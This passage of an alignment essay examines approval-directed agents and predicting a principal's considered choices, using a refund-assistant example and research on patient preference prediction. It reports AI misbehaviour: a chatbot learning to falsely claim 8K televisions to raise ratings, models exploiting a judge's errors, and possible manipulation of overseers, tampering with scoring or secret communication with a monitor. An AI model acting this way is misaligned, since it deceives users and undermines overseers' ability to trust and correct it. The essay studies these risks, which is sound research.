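Christiano defended the coin scheme by arguing that, with a strong predictor, any failure comes either from a wrong prediction or from a mistake that human oversight would also have made. Much of this section fits that defense. If the assistant pays the forger because the owner would have paid him, she is no worse off than if she had handled the request herself. She would also have given in to her friend and refunded $50 instead of $40. For a shop where the owner would otherwise answer every message, a system that failed only where she would have failed would be a considerable achievement.

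However, the defense depends on what "human oversight" means. Suppose a fraudster sends the same forged receipt forty times under different names. An owner who dealt with every request would probably notice by the fifth. But if she reviews requests one at a time, at random and without their history, she would approve each one with probability 0.95. The assistant predicts this correctly and pays all forty, even though ordinary oversight would have stopped the loss.

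The designer can fix this by showing her the recent history of similar requests whenever she reviews one. The right forecast then falls once the pattern is visible. If the designer also shows her the matching entry from the order database, the right forecast might fall to 0.02 even for the first forged receipt. Christiano's scheme gives the overseer the relevant context and plenty of time, which helps a great deal. But someone has to decide what is relevant, and the assistant may be the only one who can tell on the requests that matter most here.

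Now suppose the evidence of forgery is something the owner couldn't check, such as a faint statistical pattern that the assistant learned from millions of images. She would approve the refund even after studying the file for an afternoon. Christiano's claim then holds without qualification, but it isn't very reassuring. An employee who recognized a forgery and paid without saying anything, because the boss would have been fooled anyway, would soon be fired. The owner reasonably expects an agent that knows more than she does to use that knowledge on her behalf, so matching what she would do unaided is too low a standard in such cases.

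Departing from the forecast has a drawback too. An assistant that refuses a refund whenever it thinks she would refuse it if she knew more relies on its own view of the facts and of her values, and she can't easily check either. It would be safer for the assistant to tell her what it suspects and let her decide, which again requires a reporter that reveals what the model has found.

### Predicting patients' choices

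Doctors have faced a version of this question for decades. When a patient can't make decisions and has left no instructions, many legal systems ask a relative or other surrogate to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called *substituted judgment*. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that doctors should therefore follow that decision.

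Surrogates are not very good at predicting what patients would choose. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports on 16 studies in which patients said what they would want in hypothetical situations and surrogates guessed their answers. The surrogates guessed correctly in about 68% of 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates whom the patients had picked did no better than the next of kin. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives a median accuracy of 71% for studies relevant to dementia, with a range from 33% to 100%.

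Even these figures can overstate surrogates' skill at prediction. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients and their surrogates considered treatments for stroke. The surrogates were right 96% of the time about whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always answered yes would have been right more often.

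Shalowitz and colleagues tried a rule almost that crude. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and that the patient doesn't want it otherwise. On the scenarios where they could compare the rule with surrogates, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time.

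*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first predictor of this kind trained with machine learning. Using data on 1,811 people in Switzerland, the researchers predicted whether each would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. Their models were right up to 70.6% of the time, more often than the participants' own partners. Even the best model was still wrong in nearly three cases in ten, and a family given a prediction without a probability can't tell which cases are close.

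Critics would object even to a predictor that was nearly always right. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* describes a disagreement between people who think that respecting a patient's autonomy requires only getting "the right answer" and people who think the method matters too. On one version of the second view, a prediction should rest only on information that the patient would accept as relevant to her own preferences. A prediction based on her age and religion might fail that test even if it were correct. Other critics say that a machine can't appreciate the reasons behind a preference.

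The proposal addresses the first complaint by training a language model on the patient's own writings and records. On the second, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) argues that a doctor can respect a patient's wish to refuse treatment without understanding the reasons for it. The model could also point to evidence for people to weigh, such as an old email to someone whose father could no longer communicate after a stroke, in which the patient said he would never want to be kept alive like that. The paper adds that surrogates, who would otherwise decide, often get both the patient's reasons and his choice wrong.

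*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, traces part of the dispute to two ideas of autonomy. The first is that treatment should fit the patient's preferences, which better predictions help achieve. The second is that the patient should weigh the options and decide for herself, which neither a prediction nor a surrogate can do for her.

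Some people reject the moral claim in substituted judgment, that a surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. In interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor. The other five wouldn't use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests instead. A recurring theme was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made.

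The accuracy figures compare predictions with answers people gave about imagined illnesses, usually while well, so they don't measure endorsement either. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can ask an incapacitated patient whether a prediction was right, and that a patient who recovers may have been changed by the experience.

The shop owner's position is easier because she agreed to let the assistant act for her and can still be asked. Earp and colleagues describe a suggestion by two of their commentators, Ballantyne and Style, that would give patients similar advantages. While a patient is still able to decide, the predictor drafts an advance directive, which she corrects and approves. The approved directive then binds the doctors. An assistant could draft a refund policy for the owner in the same way, including what to do when the order database contradicts a receipt, although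 her approval would cover only the situations described in the draft.

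## Does it help to predict what the principal would choose after reflection?

When the owner takes seconds to judge a good forgery from a photo, she approves the refund 95% of the time. If she spent an afternoon on it with the order database open, she might approve it 2% of the time. A trainer can keep the same scoring rule but score forecasts against the afternoon decisions. The rule then rewards honest forecasts of her better-informed decisions, though each decision takes much longer to collect.

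The trainer can get answers closer to what the principal would endorse by giving her time or help, or by waiting until she has seen the consequences. The trainer can also ask whether she approves of an action instead of asking what she would do herself.

### Giving the principal time

More time to think mainly helps her correct careless mistakes, such as the forgotten discount codes, and impulses, such as giving in to a friend. It doesn't give her facts she has no way of finding, and an hour's thought takes 120 times as long as a 30-second answer.

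Delay can also change an answer without improving it. According to *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), people who have to wait before judging whether someone broke a rule follow its wording more closely. Earlier research suggests that the wait lets them suppress an immediate moral reaction. If so, a longer wait shouldn't change their answers further. Suppose a customer missed the return deadline because he was in hospital. The owner might approve his refund immediately but refuse it after a pause because the policy says 30 days. The first answer could still be the one she endorses.

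Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tried to reduce the need for slow judgments by using fast ones to help predict them. They asked volunteers for the probability that a statement was true. Some statements required rough estimation, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. Volunteers answered these within 15 seconds, then had another minute to revise, and then another three. For other statements, which came from politicians and journalists, volunteers could search the web and had up to eight minutes in total. The team collected more than 25,000 judgments on about 4,100 questions.

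They then trained models to predict the slow answers, but withheld most of them from the training data. The table shows the mean squared error of one of their two best models.

| Slow answers hidden | Political statements | Estimation questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.123 | 0.098 |
| 90% | 0.126 | 0.107 |
| 97% | 0.127 | 0.114 |
| Always predicting 50% | 0.137 | 0.138 |

Hiding 97% of the slow answers barely worsened predictions on the political statements, but even with all of them, the model was only slightly better than a constant guess. Evans and colleagues concluded that their data was a poor test of the idea. Slow answers were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped. They couldn't distinguish real differences between people from noise, and with fewer than 2,500 questions of each kind, their models learned little from the questions' wording. The model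 in the table used neither the wording nor the identity of the person answering.

Current language models encode far more information about such questions, so repeating the project might give better results. Ought's project page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, lists the app that collected the data as discontinued. It presents the work as a step towards *distillation*, which means training fast models to predict the judgments of people who have more and more help.

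### Many quick answers or a few careful ones?

Suppose the owner approves 70% of one kind of request when she answers in 30 seconds but would approve 55% after an hour's thought. The trainer wants to estimate the 55% and has 20 hours of her time. An estimate from quick answers has a *bias* of 15 percentage points, however many she gives. Careful answers remove the bias, but she has time for only 20, so their average varies a lot by chance.

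| Use of 20 hours | Bias | Typical chance error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 quick answers | 15 points | 0.9 points | 15.0 points |
| 20 careful answers | 0 points | 11.1 points | 11.1 points |

The total is the square root of the sum of the squares of the other two columns. The squared total is the expected increase in the Brier penalty, measured against her careful answers. It is 0.0226 for the quick answers and 0.0124 for the careful ones.

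The careful answers are more accurate here because the quick answers have a large bias. With a considered approval rate of 55%, the average of n careful answers has a variance of 0.2475/n. Its expected squared error is therefore lower than that of any number of quick answers once n exceeds 0.2475 divided by the squared bias. That takes 12 careful answers if the bias is 15 points, 100 if it is five points, and 619 if it is two. The earlier finding that it is better to spread labels over many cases applies only to labels of the same quality.

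The trainer can also combine the two kinds of answer. The owner answers a request quickly, thinks about it for an hour, and answers again. The trainer measures the average change and adjusts her quick approval rate on a larger set of requests by that amount. In 20 hours she could do this for 18 requests and answer about 220 others quickly. Suppose reflection changes her answer from approval to refusal on 15% of requests and never the reverse. The typical error is then about 9 points, smaller than with 20 careful answers alone. If reflection instead changes 20% of requests to refusals and 5% to approvals, the average change is still 15 points but is harder to measure, and the typical error is nearly 12 points. Quick answers are most useful when reflection changes them in a regular way that a model can learn.

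### Giving the principal help

An assistant can search the order database, translate a contract or check the owner's arithmetic. This gives her missing facts, including some she wouldn't have known to ask for. It may also take less of her time than working alone, although someone has to build and check the assistant. But whoever helps her can also steer her, for example by giving her a one-sided summary of a dispute.

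*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) discusses debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. In its example, the systems advise someone on where to go on vacation, and one proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can follow this exchange even if she hadn't thought of passports herself. The hope is that the most convincing argument will usually be honest, because an opponent can expose a misleading one.

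Debate could also worsen a judge's weaknesses. If she readily accepts claims that fit her prejudices, the debaters will learn to make such claims. The paper suggests that debate may help judges above some level of ability and harm those below it, but describes this as an intuition. It proposes testing debate with people in place of the AI systems.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for signs of steering: conversations that could distort a person's beliefs or values, or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users sent personal messages that the AI had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential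 for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Asking a principal whether she liked the help is therefore a poor way to check whether it steered her.

A trainer can look for signs that assistants steer the principal's choices by assigning her different assistants at random. If she approves 80% of one kind of request with the first assistant and 55% with the second, at least one of those rates is 12.5 points or more from her considered rate, whatever that is. Similar rates would be weaker evidence that the assistants are neutral, because two assistants trained in similar ways may steer her in the same direction.

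### Waiting for the consequences

Once the owner has seen how a decision turned out, she knows things she couldn't have learned by thinking longer beforehand, and she is harder to mislead with an attractive description. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with a chatbot that advised simulated customers in an online marketplace. The chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customers had to ask about them. A language model played the customers and rated the chatbot's service.

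When the ratings came right after the conversation, training made customers more satisfied but left them with worse purchases. For example, the chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The researchers then showed the simulated customer how the purchase turned out before asking for a rating. With this change, both satisfaction and the real value of the purchases rose during training. Liang and colleagues also report better outcomes and greater satisfaction in a study with real people.

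The outcomes in training were simulated too, which avoids a long wait but introduces the simulator's errors. The chatbot's claims to the customer don't affect the simulated outcome, so the chatbot can't improve that outcome by making false promises, even if the simulation is inaccurate.

The refund assistant could wait months for a real outcome if a forgery comes to light only when the shop checks its stock. Some outcomes never appear, because an honest customer who is refused may just leave, and the owner won't find out that she was wrong. The shop would have to pay some doubtful requests at random to learn how they turn out.

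The principal's later verdict also depends on luck, though a forecast averages over it. If 90% of a certain kind of customer turn out to be honest, and she is later glad to have paid the honest ones but not the others, the correct forecast of her approval is 0.9. That figure doesn't include how much the payments to dishonest customers cost her.

Christiano illustrates this in Arbital's *Approval directed agents* with a robot that must decide whether to drive over a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing. Suppose its overseer knows whether the bridge will collapse, and rates the better option 1 and the other 0. Driving has an expected rating of 0.99, so the robot drives. If the overseer instead rates driving −1,000 when the bridge will collapse, the expected rating falls to about −9, and the robot doesn't drive. Christiano suggests that the overseer either rate outcomes by how good or bad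 they are, or give a low rating to any action that was too risky given what the robot knew.

### Approving an action instead of choosing it

In the same article, Christiano proposes an *approval-directed agent*, which estimates the rating its overseer would give each possible action "if he considered it at length" and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Evans's *Predicting Slow Judgment* describes the same goal for models that predict slow judgments.

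Approval handles the cases of the shouting customer and the assistant that can't make phone calls, because the owner rates what the assistant should do rather than what she would do herself. Rating a proposed action usually takes less work than doing the task, but each rating covers only one action.

The owner's understanding limits what the agent can do. An approval-directed chess player makes moves that look good to its owner, which may not be the best moves. The agent also searches for actions with high predicted approval, so it can find ones that the predictor or the owner overrates. Christiano proposed using approval to choose the agent's internal steps as well. The owner would disapprove of a search for ways to fool her, so the agent wouldn't carry one out. He left open how to build such an agent.

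Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a version of this approach that someone could program. One model proposes actions, and the system carries out 99% of them without review. For the rest, a second model decides whether to challenge the proposed action. If it does, a person scores both the proposal and the challenge, with help from other AI assistants. The second model gives her a critic as well as an adviser, which is one reply to the worry about steering. But the models still have to explain their actions well enough for her to judge, and the scheme fails if a model learns to manipulate her or tamper with the scoring. Christiano had earlier recommended screening the models' output with a slightly weaker model, but dropped the idea because the stronger models might secretly communicate with the weaker one.

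In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied how many careful ratings such a system would need in two fields where quality is hard to judge. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert. Most of the training used a cheaper judge based on the model being trained, which they repeatedly updated with new feedback from the stronger model.

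Training directly on the expert's scores used on the order of 100,000 ratings. The table shows how much of the resulting improvement each method achieved.

| Method | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap judge, not updated | 8% | 39% |
| Judge with grading guidelines based on expert feedback | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer ratings | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Judge trained on a small amount of expert feedback | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
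| Judge trained on more expert feedback | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Without updates to the judge, training against it raised the expert's scores at first, then lowered them within a few hundred steps, as one would expect from a search that finds a predictor's errors. Written feedback made the judge much more robust. A judge trained only on the expert's numerical scores for stories began to mislead the model within 200 steps of every update, even with the larger amount of data.

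The result suggests that the owner should explain some of her careful judgments instead of just recording a yes or no. But the smaller amount of training still used about 3,000 expert ratings at the start and 1,500 more at each update. At an hour each, the first 3,000 would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and a human expert might be less consistent than the model that stood in for one. They also measured the quality of the trained model's work but not whether the judge gave honest probabilities.

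### When reflection could end in different places

Suppose the owner refuses a request after reading fraud reports and then letters from customers, but would have approved it if she had read the letters first. A trainer who picks the order at random can score forecasts of her answer, and the honest forecast gives approval a probability of 0.5. But both answers fit the description of what she would choose "on reflection" equally well.

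*Reflective equilibrium* is the answer a person would give after overcoming their biases and gaining all the knowledge and time they need. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* questions whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people, and predicts that people would still disagree even if they reached it. It argues that an AI system can still be aligned if it recognizes this uncertainty and chooses actions that are acceptable either way, or waits for people to think further. For example, the refund assistant could ask the customer for another proof of purchase. Waiting works less well when delay is harmful, such as when the customer needs the money for rent.

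Christiano had a similar concern about long reflection. Someone who thought for a very long time might come to care less about the real world or become convinced they live in a simulation. He therefore preferred to predict what a person would say after a few hours at their desk under normal conditions. The trainer can collect such answers, and they are less likely to drift far from the person's ordinary values.

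### Predicting reflection that never happens

A scoring rule can't score a forecast of what the principal would say after a year of reflection unless she spends that year reflecting. The trainer can score forecasts of her answers after ten minutes, an hour and an afternoon, and hope that the model extends the pattern correctly. If her approval rate falls from 70% to 62% to 55% over those times, it might level off at 50%, or rise again if she thinks of a new argument. A model that gives her afternoon answer when asked about a year would score just as well in training as one that predicts her answer after a year correctly. This is a version of the human simulator problem, with her afternoon answer in place of the human's judgment and her answer after a year in place of the truth.

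Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, gives a reason to expect predictions of a principal's choice after reflection to fail when the reflection involves a lot of learning. He thinks language models can imitate a person as he is today, or as he would be after a month of introductory category theory, but doubts that they can imitate the process of learning well enough to predict someone who spends years building a new field. That person's brain keeps changing, and each new idea builds on earlier ones, while the model's weights stay fixed, so it has to keep everything new in its context window.

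Byrnes imagined a model whose training data contained no linear algebra. He predicted that it couldn't develop the subject further even if it were given several textbooks. A commenter replied that the model could write explanations for itself and build on them, much as it does when it reasons before answering. Byrnes answered that these explanations would be more text that the model had to understand from scratch each time it produced a word. He acknowledged that nobody had run this experiment.

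Byrnes's argument is a weak objection to predicting what a principal would choose about refunds after an afternoon's thought, because that prediction needs no concepts that are new to the model. It matters more for earlier proposals to build very capable approval-directed agents by repeatedly training models to imitate people who have AI help. Byrnes has long doubted that those methods would produce systems powerful enough to matter.

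Byrnes still thinks the idea of approval direction may be worth saving. An agent that tries to get a high rating in the future could do so by deceiving the rater. An agent that judges each plan by the rater's present standards would reject the deception, because she would disapprove of it now. Byrnes compares this to someone who takes pride in being honest because a person he admires values honesty. Such a person would be reluctant to trick the one he admires into thinking him honest, even if he were sure it would work.

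An AI system would need to learn a model of the person whose approval it seeks, and that model could be wrong about her. She may also be unable to judge a plan that depends on ideas she doesn't understand, just as the shop owner can't check a forgery that shows up only as a faint statistical pattern. Byrnes doesn't yet know whether the human example points to a solution to either problem.
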